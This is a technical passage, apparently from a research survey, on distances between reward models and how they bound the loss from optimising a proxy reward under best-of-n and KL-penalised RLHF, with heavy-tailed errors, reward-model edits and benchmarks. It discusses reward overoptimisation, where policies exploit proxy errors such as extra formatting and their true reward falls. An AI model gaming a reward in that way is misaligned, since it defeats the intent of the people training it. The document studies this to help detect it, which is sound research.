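Giving every possible response equal weight keeps K, the largest probability ratio in EPIC's regret bound, to at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, as Gleave and colleagues note. That limit may be acceptable for a small grid. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, however, a policy that gives one of them with a probability of just 1 in 1,000 makes K at least 10⁴⁹⁷, which is too large for any measurable distance to offset.

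A uniform sample would also consist of gibberish. Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards are unreliable far from their training data, so two good reward models could disagree about random tokens for reasons irrelevant to real responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha's scores were roughly normally distributed for responses from a Llama chat model but had heavier tails for random token sequences.

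Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. For text, this means responses that some language model might actually write.

### A regret bound for whole responses

The regret bound becomes simpler when a response counts as one action. Divide the centred rewards of A and B by their standard deviations under the coverage distribution, and call the results a and b. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so

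E[ (a − b)² ] = 2 − 2ρ = 4D².

Let π_A be the policy obtained by optimising A, and π_B the one obtained by optimising B, which earns at least as much under b as π_A does. The loss from using π_B is then at most the error made by swapping a for b under each policy:

E_A[a] − E_B[a] ≤ E_A|a − b| + E_B|a − b|,

where E_A and E_B are averages over the responses of π_A and π_B. If neither policy is more than K times as likely as the coverage distribution to give any response, the average of (a − b)² under either policy is at most K · 4D². The average of |a − b| is therefore at most 2D√K, and

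regret ≤ 4 · √K · D,

in standard deviations of the true centred reward.

For best-of-n, K is at most n when the coverage distribution is the starting model. This is because best-of-n can return a response only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which has probability at most n times that of a single draw. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this fact in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. With n = 16 and D = 0.1, the bound is 4 × 4 × 0.1 = 1.6 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 with a perfect reward model improves on the starting model by only 1.77 standard deviations, so nearly all of this benefit could be lost without violating the bound.

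*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a less demanding measure of coverage: the average ratio between the two probabilities over the policy's own responses, rather than the largest ratio. For best-of-n this average is at most n²/(2n − 1), or 8.3 for n = 16, which lowers the bound from 1.6 to 1.15.

KL-penalised training is harder to bound, because the ratio grows exponentially with the score divided by β. If the scores are normally distributed, the ratio has no maximum. Even the average ratio is about 39 for a policy with a KL divergence of 1.84, the limit for best-of-16. With that average, the bound allows a loss of 2.5 standard deviations, more than the 1.9 the policy can gain. Limiting the ratio also limits the KL divergence, but the converse isn't true.

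Measuring disagreement by pairs doesn't help much either. Sriraman and Block show that the best-of-n win rate against the starting model can differ between two reward models by at most n times the share of pairs on which they disagree. Two models with jointly normal scores and a distance of 0.1 disagree on 6.4 percent of pairs. With n = 16, the limit is above 100 percent and so gives no information.

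Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of best-of-n grows in proportion to √n times the root-mean-square error of the reward model, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on n. The errors in these cases affect responses that the starting model rarely gives, so a low average error on that model's responses doesn't guarantee low regret. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as n increased.

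### If the scores are jointly normal

The bound allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors. Suppose instead that a and b are jointly normal for every prompt. A response with a score of b then has an expected true reward of ρb, so best-of-n with B keeps a fraction ρ of the gain available with A. Since ρ = 1 − 2D², it keeps 98 percent of the gain at a distance of 0.1, for any n. The table compares the bound with this result for n = 16, where the gain with A is 1.77.

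| Distance D | Loss allowed, largest ratio | Loss allowed, average ratio | Loss if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.15 | 0.035 |
| 0.30 | 4.80 | 3.45 | 0.32 |

At D = 0.1, the worst case is about 45 times the normal case. A developer can't determine from the distance alone which case is closer to the truth.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same kind of formula for a true reward plus independent normal noise. In this formula, the true reward always increases with the score. In their experiments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and trained smaller models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the large model's score rose and then fell, contrary to the formula. For best-of-n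 it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. They had chosen this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000. They conclude that the errors were not simply independent normal noise.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal errors are a favourable case because very large ones are extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues show why heavy tails undermine a KL penalty. Suppose a reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a policy raises the probability of such responses to 1/t. This adds about 1 to the average score (1/t × t). The KL divergence is about 0.013 for t = 1,000 and 0.00003 for t = 1,000,000, so it shrinks as t grows while the gain stays the same. With standard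 normal errors, raising the probability to 1/t gives a KL divergence of about 5 at t = 10 and 50 at t = 100.

When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies therefore reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while their true reward is no better than that model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but think training is more likely to produce other policies. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

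One can't tell from the distance D whether the error has a heavy tail. The error in the example has finite variance, so scaling it down by a constant factor can make D as small as one likes, but the tail stays heavy. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) works out the consequences for best-of-n when the true reward is bounded.

| Error added to the true reward | Average true reward as n grows |
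|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace, whose tail falls exponentially | Levels off below the maximum |
| Student's t, with a heavy tail | Eventually returns to the starting model's average |
| Normal, but with the largest spread for bad responses | Can fall below the starting model's average |

In simulations with n up to 512, four heavy-tailed error distributions produced a decline at all six tested correlations between score and true reward. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and moved it to larger n, but did not prevent it. The last row of the table shows that normal errors can also produce a decline if their size depends on quality. One simulated reward model of this kind failed despite a ranking accuracy of 82.8 percent.

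Yano and Ishibashi (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, which treats selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect responses. For example, suppose half of all responses are correct, and scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. Correct responses then outnumber incorrect ones by 1.7 to 1 among those scoring above 2, but incorrect responses outnumber correct ones by more than 13 to 1 among those scoring above 5.

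Best-of-n offers some protection, because it can't make a rare response more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n. Under this bound, best-of-n can't reach extreme scores at negligible KL divergence, as KL-penalised training can, but the true reward can still return to its starting level.

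The evidence from real reward models is fairly reassuring, though limited. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of 16,000 responses from the Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score highly. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But they studied only two reward models, and they expect real errors to depend on the quality of the response. Gui and colleagues tested many more combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

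### Measuring the loss directly

For best-of-n, a developer who can query both reward models can directly measure the loss from using B instead of A, so they don't need a bound. With a pool of 32 responses to each prompt, the developer can find the response that B scores highest among n and the one that A scores highest, then compare A's scores for the two. Averaging the difference over prompts gives the actual loss for every n up to 32.

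A reward model can look sound in a small pool of responses and fail in a larger one, so results from the pool can't support conclusions about larger n. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the true quality of the top-scoring fraction δ of responses can alter the result of best-of-n by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the range of the true reward. If δ is 0.001, this limit is about 1.6 percent of the range for n = 16 and 63 percent for n = 1,000.

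When A stands for human judgement, the developer needs labels for the top-scoring responses in particular. Gui and colleagues compare the average quality of these responses with the average for all responses. If the top responses are worse, they set a limit on n using half of the data and check it on the other half. *Best-of-Tails*, a method also from 2026, instead estimates the shape of the upper tail from the reward model's scores. This requires no labels, but scores alone can't show whether the top responses are good.

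### Where to get the responses

KL-penalised training has no equivalent shortcut, because the developer doesn't know in advance what the trained policy will write. Each source of responses suits some purposes and has gaps.

| Source of responses | Best suited to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Best-of-n with a small n, and the start of training | Responses that become common only through training |
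| Current policy | The next stage of training | Responses that the policy has stopped giving or has not yet begun to give |
| Best-of-n picks or a trained policy's outputs | Flaws that this optimisation exploits | Flaws that optimising the other reward model would exploit |
| Several language models | A comparison before the developer has chosen a policy | Flaws in responses that none of these models gives |
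| Responses on which two reward models disagree | Finding specific faults | Errors that both models share, and how common a fault is |

Samples from the current policy are a natural choice during training because the next update depends on them. Predicting later behaviour from them is a separate problem.

Distances measured on responses from different sources are not directly comparable. If two reward models have jointly normal scores and a distance of 0.10 on the starting model's responses, their distance is about 0.18 on responses that one of them has picked by best-of-16. The distance is larger because the picked responses all have high scores, so the same errors are larger relative to the remaining spread, even though the models are no less accurate. A developer should compare distances on a common sample or also report the size of the errors.

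Mixing responses from several policies limits K. If a sample contains equal numbers of responses from m policies to every prompt, none of those policies can be more than m times as likely as the mixture to give any response. With two policies and a distance of 0.1, the regret bound between them is 0.57 standard deviations of the true reward on the mixture. The limit applies only to policies in the mixture, so it is more useful for checking a trained policy than for predicting the result of training. It also assumes that the prompts match those of real users. A sample with few coding questions can hide a disagreement about code, whichever models write the responses.

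### Searching for disagreement

A developer can also look for the responses on which two reward models differ most. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For reward models A and B, they select the prompt and pair of responses, y and y′, with the largest value of

| [ A(x, y) − A(x, y′) ] − [ B(x, y) − B(x, y′) ] |,

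after rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the whole dataset. Per-prompt offsets cancel in each difference.

One study compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts, each with five responses drawn from 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, it selected the ten pairs of responses on which the two models disagreed most. This left 450 comparisons to label, instead of 10,000 for every pair of responses. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better. On a subset of 200 comparisons, it agreed with the majority vote of three researchers 94.5 percent of the time.

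Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge on 91.6 percent of its comparisons, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on only 24.9 percent. In each comparison, two of the ten models preferred opposite responses, so one of them had to disagree with the judge, and the average across all ten is almost exactly 50 percent. A model's percentage therefore measures how often it is right when another model disagrees with it, and a model with a low percentage may still be right about most ordinary responses. A correlation computed on these comparisons would greatly overstate the distance between models on typical text, because the comparisons include only disagreements.

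The rescaling also brings back part of the offset problem. The lowest and highest scores in the dataset can come from different prompts, so rescaling shrinks the differences within prompts more for a reward model whose offsets vary widely. Dividing by the standard deviation of the centred rewards would avoid this. The search covers only responses already in the pool, so it would have missed the rare phrase in the earlier example unless one of the 20 language models had written it.

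### When to measure again

A distance measured on the starting model's responses becomes less informative as the policy moves away from that model. The developer should measure it again at intervals during training, and whenever the prompts change, n increases or β falls.

In the example with the rare phrase, the distance between A and B is 0.005 on the starting model's responses. After training on B with β equal to one standard deviation, the distance on the new policy's responses is 0.44. The phrase now appears in 1.3 percent of responses, so a new sample of 16,000 would contain about 200 examples. At that point the policy has lost little of its true reward, and the developer can still correct the reward model before halving β.

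## Distances and related measures tried on real reward models

One of the following studies computes EPIC for a model that scores images. The others compare text reward models by the distribution of their scores, by how their score differences vary with features of the responses, or by how they rank responses. None computes EPIC or a STARC metric between two text reward models. What these results imply about distance depends on what the researchers standardised, which responses they used and what they took as the true reward.

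### EPIC for a model that scores images

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* trains simulated robots using CLIP's scores as the reward. In one task, a humanoid robot has to kneel, and the score is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the current image and the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling". No formula exists for judging whether the robot is kneeling, so one of the researchers labelled images by hand according to whether they showed the goal.

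As noted earlier, EPIC here reduces to the Pearson distance between CLIP's scores and these labels. With labels of 1 for goal images and 0 for all others, the correlation is

ρ = √( p(1 − p) / V ) · (mean score of goal images − mean score of other images),

where p is the share of goal images and V is the variance of CLIP's scores. The distance therefore measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but it also depends on p. Suppose goal images score 2 units higher on average, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. If half of the images show the goal, the distance is 0.38. If only 5 percent do, it is 0.55, although CLIP separates the groups equally well. The same would happen with text if the true reward were a label for correct or incorrect maths answers. The distance would depend on how often the policy answers correctly.

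The researchers compared four CLIP models of different sizes on the kneeling task, using images from policies trained with the largest model. The distance from the human labels fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. But over two random seeds, robots trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained with the largest always did. The steady fall in distance did not show at what point training would start to work.

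Goal labels also can't show whether the scores guide a robot towards the goal. In a simpler task, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, CLIP's score with the standard graphics peaked in roughly the right place but did not rise steadily towards it, and training failed. With more realistic graphics and a correction to the score, it rose more steadily and training succeeded. Scores that rise as the robot approaches the goal can even increase the distance from goal labels, because they vary among states that are all labelled 0.

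### Comparing distributions of scores

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared text reward models during repeated rounds of RLHF. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy again. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences in place of people. Researchers call a model used this way a gold reward model, and they call the reward model that the policy optimises a proxy.

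The usual way to detect overoptimisation is to compare the average proxy score with the average gold score. Wolf and colleagues wanted a measure that also captures differences among the highest scores, which matter most to an optimiser. They scaled each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of scores:

MMD² = E[ k(u, u′) ] + E[ k(v, v′) ] − 2·E[ k(u, v) ].

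Here u and u′ are two independently drawn proxy scores, and v and v′ are two gold scores. The function k is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. If the proxy has a cluster of very high scores with no counterpart among the gold scores, the MMD is positive.

The paper proves that the scaling makes two reward models identical if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. But the scaling subtracts a single mean taken over all prompts, so it does not remove per-prompt offsets. In an earlier example, model B gave the same three scores as model A on one prompt and scored every response 10 points higher on a second. After scaling, A's scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, each occurring twice, while B's range from −1.18 to −0.79 on one prompt and from 0.79 to 1.18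 on the other. The MMD between them is positive, although both models lead to the same policy. Wolf and colleagues could not have centred the scores within prompts, because they drew only one response to each prompt and every centred score would have been zero.

Comparing distributions also ignores which response received which score. Suppose a reward model's scores are spread symmetrically around their mean, and a second model reverses the sign of each. The distributions are identical, so the MMD is zero, while the Pearson distance is 1. Two unrelated models with normally distributed scores also have an MMD of zero. An MMD of zero therefore doesn't show that two models are equivalent. Equivalent models can also have a positive MMD.

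The MMD between proxy and gold scores fell at first, then rose as the policy moved far from its starting point. It rose fastest in the first round, where the gold score also collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. Over four rounds, the average proxy and gold scores moved closer together, with diminishing gains after the third. The timing of the MMD's rise is consistent with it detecting overoptimisation, but the paper doesn't specify the sample on which the scaling constants were computed. If Wolf and colleagues rescaled the scores at every checkpoint, they removed any gap between the averages before the comparison, and the MMD reflects only the shapes of the distributions. If they kept the constants fixed, a growing gap would raise the MMD by itself.

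A second response to each prompt would have made it possible to correlate the two models' score differences, which removes offsets and keeps the pairing. Scoring the evaluation responses with the gold model took about 18 hours per run, compared with 35 for training, so scoring a second response to each prompt would have added about 18 hours per run.

### Forecasting the effect of changing a reward model

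A distance has no direction. Two replacements for a reward model can be equally far from the original, yet one makes the policy write longer responses and the other makes it write shorter ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, forecast such changes with a calculation that needs the same data as the within-prompt correlation:

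1. Sample about 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with the old and the new reward model, and take the difference Δr = r_new − r_old for each response.
3. For each prompt, compute the covariance between Δr and a feature f of the response, such as its length, and average over prompts.

The forecast change in the average of f, compared with continuing on the old reward model, is

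κ · E[ Cov(f, Δr | x) ],

where κ reflects how far training moves the policy. For example, suppose three equally likely responses to a prompt have 0, 5 and 10 headers, and the new model changes their scores by 2, 1 and −1. The covariance is −5, so with κ = 0.1 the policy should use 0.5 fewer headers on average. Adding an offset to the new model's scores for this prompt would not change the covariance.

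The formula follows from the way training reweights responses. If one small step of size η multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(ηr), the average of f changes by about η · Cov(f, r). Replacing the old reward with the new one therefore changes the step's effect by η · Cov(f, Δr). For small changes in the reward, the same formula holds at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with κ = 1/β.

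A small Pearson distance D also limits the first-order change in every feature. If the centred rewards of both models have a standard deviation of 1, the average of (Δr)² after centring is 4D², so the covariance of Δr with any feature is at most 2D times that feature's within-prompt standard deviation. The covariances identify which features will change.

Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores of every edited model with the original model's mean and standard deviation, rather than each model's own, which preserves differences in scale between the models. This suits their training algorithm, RLOO. It subtracts from each score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the spread, so a reward model with more widely spread scores moves the policy faster.

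### How well the forecasts worked

To test edits with known contents, they retrained the reward model on data that included pairs of responses differing only in one formatting feature. They shifted the target preference on those pairs to make the feature more or less valuable. Eight edited models combined changes to four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. A ninth model, the placebo, kept the original preferences. They trained six starting policies, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on each of the nine models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. They fixed the forecasts before the runs began.

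Two of the edits made responses run to the length limit, so Wang and colleagues excluded them under a rule they had also set in advance. For the other six edits, the forecast change in a formatting feature had the same sign at all six starting policies in 20 of 24 cases. In all 20, the feature had changed in the forecast direction by the end of training.

The table compares the covariance with a simpler predictor, which uses the average drop in score when someone deletes a feature from a response. It shows how much of the change after 200 steps each predictor explains.

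| Feature | Covariance | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

Feature weights work well for the features that the researchers edited but barely help with length. An edit that favours headers also tends to raise the scores of long responses, because they contain more headers, and their scores can rise for other reasons too. The covariance includes all these effects without needing a list of features to remove.

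The 82 percent figure somewhat overstates the accuracy of the forecasts, because the researchers fitted κ to the same runs, with one value for each feature. In a stricter test, they kept those values fixed and replaced the original reward model with three others, two trained on 20,000 pairs and one on 80,000. The covariance explained 66 percent of the change from three starting policies, and all seven forecasts with a consistent sign were right. With GRPO, Wang and colleagues first divided each score by the standard deviation for its prompt, as the algorithm does. The forecasts then got all 22 consistent signs right and explained 75 percent of the change, again with κ fitted to the runs.

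The fitted values of κ for the three features in the table were between 41 and 49, while the formula for the optimal policy implies 1/β = 200. After 200 steps, the policies had moved less than a quarter as far as that formula predicts. In longer runs with three values of β, the policy's initial speed hardly depended on β. This complicates the case for ignoring scale. Doubling both β and every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but early in training with RLOO it would roughly double how fast the policy changes. A developer who plans a short run would have to adjust the learning rate as well.

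The calculation takes much less compute than training. The 54 training runs took about 770 GPU-hours, or 14 each, while all the sampling, scoring and reward-model training in the project took under 100.

### Where the forecasts fail

Developers usually care more about quality than about headers. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the same formula to the gap between the original proxy's score and a gold score, which was the average score from two stronger reward models. A growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the proxy. The table gives the rank correlation between the forecast and observed changes in this gap.

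| Test | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Six edited models, RLOO | 0.94 | −0.77 |
| Six edited models, RLOO, equal spread of scores | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Six edited models, GRPO | 0.89 | −0.83 |
| Three replacement models, RLOO | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the edited models, the forecasts rank the early effects well but put the later ones in nearly reverse order. A short trial run would also have predicted the later ranking badly, because the observed ranking reversed between steps 25 and 200. The three replacement models kept their order, but three items fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

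One reason for the reversal may be that the edits had nearly the same forecast effects. All six average covariances with the gap were between −0.009 and 0.009, while those for the replacement models ranged from −0.033 to −0.065. By the end, the gap had grown by up to 0.23 standard deviations under the edited models, so effects that a first-order forecast leaves out could easily have determined the order. Wang and colleagues point instead to how far the policy moved. The gap grew most under the edits that moved the policy furthest from its starting point in KL divergence. However, when they tested this in new runs, the gold score did not consistently fall as the distance grew.

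The forecasts were also wrong after edits that made headers less valuable. By step 200, the policy had dropped two to three times as many headers as predicted. A separate experiment lowered the value of both headers and list markers, then recomputed the covariance from the policy at step 400. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled with β = 0.02 but had changed sign with β = 0.005, so in the latter case the edited model now favoured formatting relative to the placebo. A comparison on the starting policy's responses could not have revealed either change.

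They also applied the method to 13 earlier modifications of a reward model, such as length penalties and spot checks by a stronger model, whose results they already knew. The forecasts ranked the changes in the gap accurately, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99, but their correlations with changes in the gold score were only 0.28 to 0.51. A gap can shrink because the proxy's score falls, even if the responses get no better. All of these experiments use policies from the same small family, so the effects may differ in size for larger policies.

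### Rank correlations between ten reward models

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten open reward models with each other. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

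For each pair of models, they computed Kendall's τ over the tokens the models share. This rank correlation is the share of response pairs that both models order the same way, minus the share they order differently. It depends only on the order of responses to one prompt, so it is insensitive to the same differences between models as best-of-n.

All the correlations were positive, but they varied widely. They are hard to interpret because most tokens in the sample are not plausible answers. The lowest-scoring tokens for one model were mostly fragments of computer code, while those for another model from the same developer were mostly slurs and words for violence. So a correlation over the whole vocabulary depends heavily on how the models rank answers that hardly any policy would give.

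A second comparison used more sensible responses, taken from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between two things, people or concepts, such as sliced bread and bike lanes. Christian and colleagues had the ten models score more than 7,000 entries as answers to a similar question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The average τ was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. Ignoring ties, this means two models agree on about 78 percent of pairs, and a model agrees with the human ranking on about 65 percent.

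If the scores were jointly normal, these values would correspond to Pearson correlations of 0.76 and 0.44, and to distances of about 0.35 and 0.53. The conversion is rough because scores over the full vocabulary had a long tail of high values. The distances also cover only one prompt with very short answers, so they can't be used to estimate the distance between the same models on ordinary conversations.

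The researchers also looked for what makes two models agree. Models tended to agree more if they had the same base model, the same developer or a similar size, or if they were close to each other on the RewardBench leaderboard. A regression on leaderboard position and base model explained 80 percent of the variation in the correlations, though part of that fit would come from each model's perfect correlation with itself if the calculation included those entries. The base model still matters when choosing a reference, because two reward models can agree through what they inherited from the same language model.

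### Substitutes for the true reward

A gold reward model can score any response, which makes it convenient for computing distances. But these are distances from the gold model, and the triangle inequality only gives bounds on the proxy's distance from people's preferences. If a proxy is 0.10 from the gold model and the gold model is 0.30 from people's preferences, the proxy could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40 from those preferences. If a larger or better proxy matched the same gold model more closely, its distance from people's preferences would approach 0.30, the gold model's own error.

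The results on formatting show why that error is hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues introduce headers and lists as features that can earn high scores without helping a careful reader. But when they deleted headers and bold text from responses, the average gold score fell by 0.31 standard deviations and the average proxy score by 0.17. When they also deleted list markers, the total drop was only 0.22 for the gold score but 0.49 for the proxy. Headers may help readers, or the gold models may share some of the proxy's bias, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

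Agreement among many reward models is not a safe substitute either. If each model's score were the true reward plus an error independent of the other models' errors, the correlation between two models would be the product of their correlations with the truth. On the EloEverything entries, taking the human ranking as the truth, that product is 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.19, but the correlation estimated from the models' actual agreement is 0.76. Noise in the human ranking could explain the discrepancy only if that ranking's correlation with the truth were about 0.50. More likely, the models share a large part of their deviation from the human ranking.

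Shared errors also make averaging much less useful. With these correlations, the average of all ten models would correlate at 0.50 with the human ranking, only slightly above the 0.44 of a single model. With independent errors, it would reach 0.84. A tight cluster of models can therefore be far from what people prefer, and a developer who used its centre as the reference would favour candidates that make the same mistakes.

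Some of the differences from the human ranking that the models share look like plain errors. People ranked the entry "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training models to avoid harmful text may have taught them to mark down any mention of certain groups. Other differences may come from the comparison itself. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, they see pictures, and they answer the question "Which do you rank higher?", which differs slightly from the question given to the models.

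Human ratings of the actual responses are a more direct reference, but they are noisy. Suppose that, within each prompt, individual taste and carelessness add as much variance to a single rating as real differences in quality do. Even a perfect reward model would then be at a distance of 0.38 from one annotator's ratings. Averaging the ratings of 25 annotators would reduce this to about 0.10. When two reward models are compared with the same ratings, the same noise affects both distances, so the models' order is more reliable than either distance.

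Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human annotations, 25 per example, for open-ended requests, where many answers can be equally good. They report that reward models match human ratings less well when responses are of similar overall quality but annotators disagree about them. More annotators make the average rating more precise, but when tastes differ, that average may not describe anyone's preferences well. A reward model could be close to the average and still be far from what most users want.

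To keep offsets out of a correlation with such ratings, a developer has to centre the average ratings in the same way as the scores. This requires several rated responses to each prompt.

The same study also suggests that drawing those responses from several language models to get variety may add few new ideas. When 25 models each wrote 50 responses to the request "Write a metaphor about time", most of the responses fell into two visible groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Two reward models compared on such a pool could look close without having scored an unusual answer.

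## Benchmark scores and the behaviour of the trained model

Benchmarking a reward model takes little compute. A typical model with 8 billion parameters needs about eight minutes to complete a current benchmark. A developer has a reason to compute a distance as well only if the distance predicts the results of training better than a benchmark score does, or provides information that the score can't.

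### How the benchmarks score a reward model

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which measures pairwise accuracy, so guessing would score 50 percent. The pairs cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and the rejected response often has a specific fault, such as a bug in a program. A fifth group comes from older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others in the final score, partly because its labels are noisy.

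*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to RewardBench and has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so random guessing scores 25 percent. This is harder than judging pairs. A reward model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get only 73 percent of these items right. On average, reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. About 70 percent of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them.

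The sixth domain, Ties, contains 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and the rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. If a reward model gives red a 5, green a 4 and brown a 1, it passes both tests, because green is 3 points above brown and only 1 point below red. If red scores 9 instead, the model fails the second test. Best-of-n would return red in both cases. But if red and green are equally probable before training, KL-penalised training with β = 1 would make red about 3 times as common as green with the first set of scores and about 150 times as common with the second.

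Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous language models. PPE measures the reward model's accuracy on these pairs and how well it reproduces the users' ranking of 20 language models and the win rates between them. Three more metrics measure whether the reward model's confidence in its ranking is justified.

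The second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and general knowledge, each with 32 responses from a single language model. A program marks each response right or wrong. PPE then measures accuracy on pairs, the results of best-of-n for n up to 32, and the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one. Before computing this area, Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling would make no difference if they computed the area for each prompt separately, so they presumably pool responses across prompts.

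| Metric | Ignores per-prompt offsets | Ignores scale | Uses relative gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, accuracy on pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| RewardBench 2, one correct response in four | Yes | Yes | No |
| RewardBench 2, Ties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PPE, accuracy on pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPE, ranking of language models and win rates | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPE, three confidence metrics | Yes | Yes | No |
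| PPE, best-of-n results | Yes | Yes | No |
| PPE, area under the ROC curve | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for rankings, win rates and confidence hold only if every win counts the same, whatever its margin. Every metric in the table ignores offsets, so centring gives a distance no advantage over a benchmark. The metrics also ignore a scale that varies between prompts. Tuning β can't correct this variation, but a distance with one common scale would detect it.

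### Accuracy and regret

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts regret. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared a policy π optimised on the proxy with a policy π* optimised on the gold model, using

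[ J(π) − J(π₀) ] / [ J(π*) − J(π₀) ],

where J is the average gold score and π₀ is the starting policy. The ratio is 1 if using the proxy loses nothing and 0 if the policy doesn't improve at all.

Accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and responses had a Pearson correlation with this ratio of 0.75 for best-of-n (n = 1,280) and 0.64 for PPO. The rank correlations were 0.75 and 0.61. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to very different results. As n grew, the gold score hardly fell with some pairs but dropped noticeably with others. The PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate comparison, the rank correlation for PPO rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of β = 0.05, so accuracy may be a better guide to ordinary training than the main result suggests.

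Wen and colleagues also varied the test responses. When these came from the policy's own starting model, the rank correlation was 0.65 for PPO and 0.64 for best-of-n. Responses from three other language models gave 0.53 to 0.60 for PPO and 0.68 to 0.70 for best-of-n. The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the chosen response was among the highest-ranked and the rejected one was in the middle. For best-of-n, it was most predictive when a middling response was paired with a poor one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which makes agreement on high-scoring responses more important. A developer who computes a distance for reinforcement learning should therefore include very good responses in the sample.

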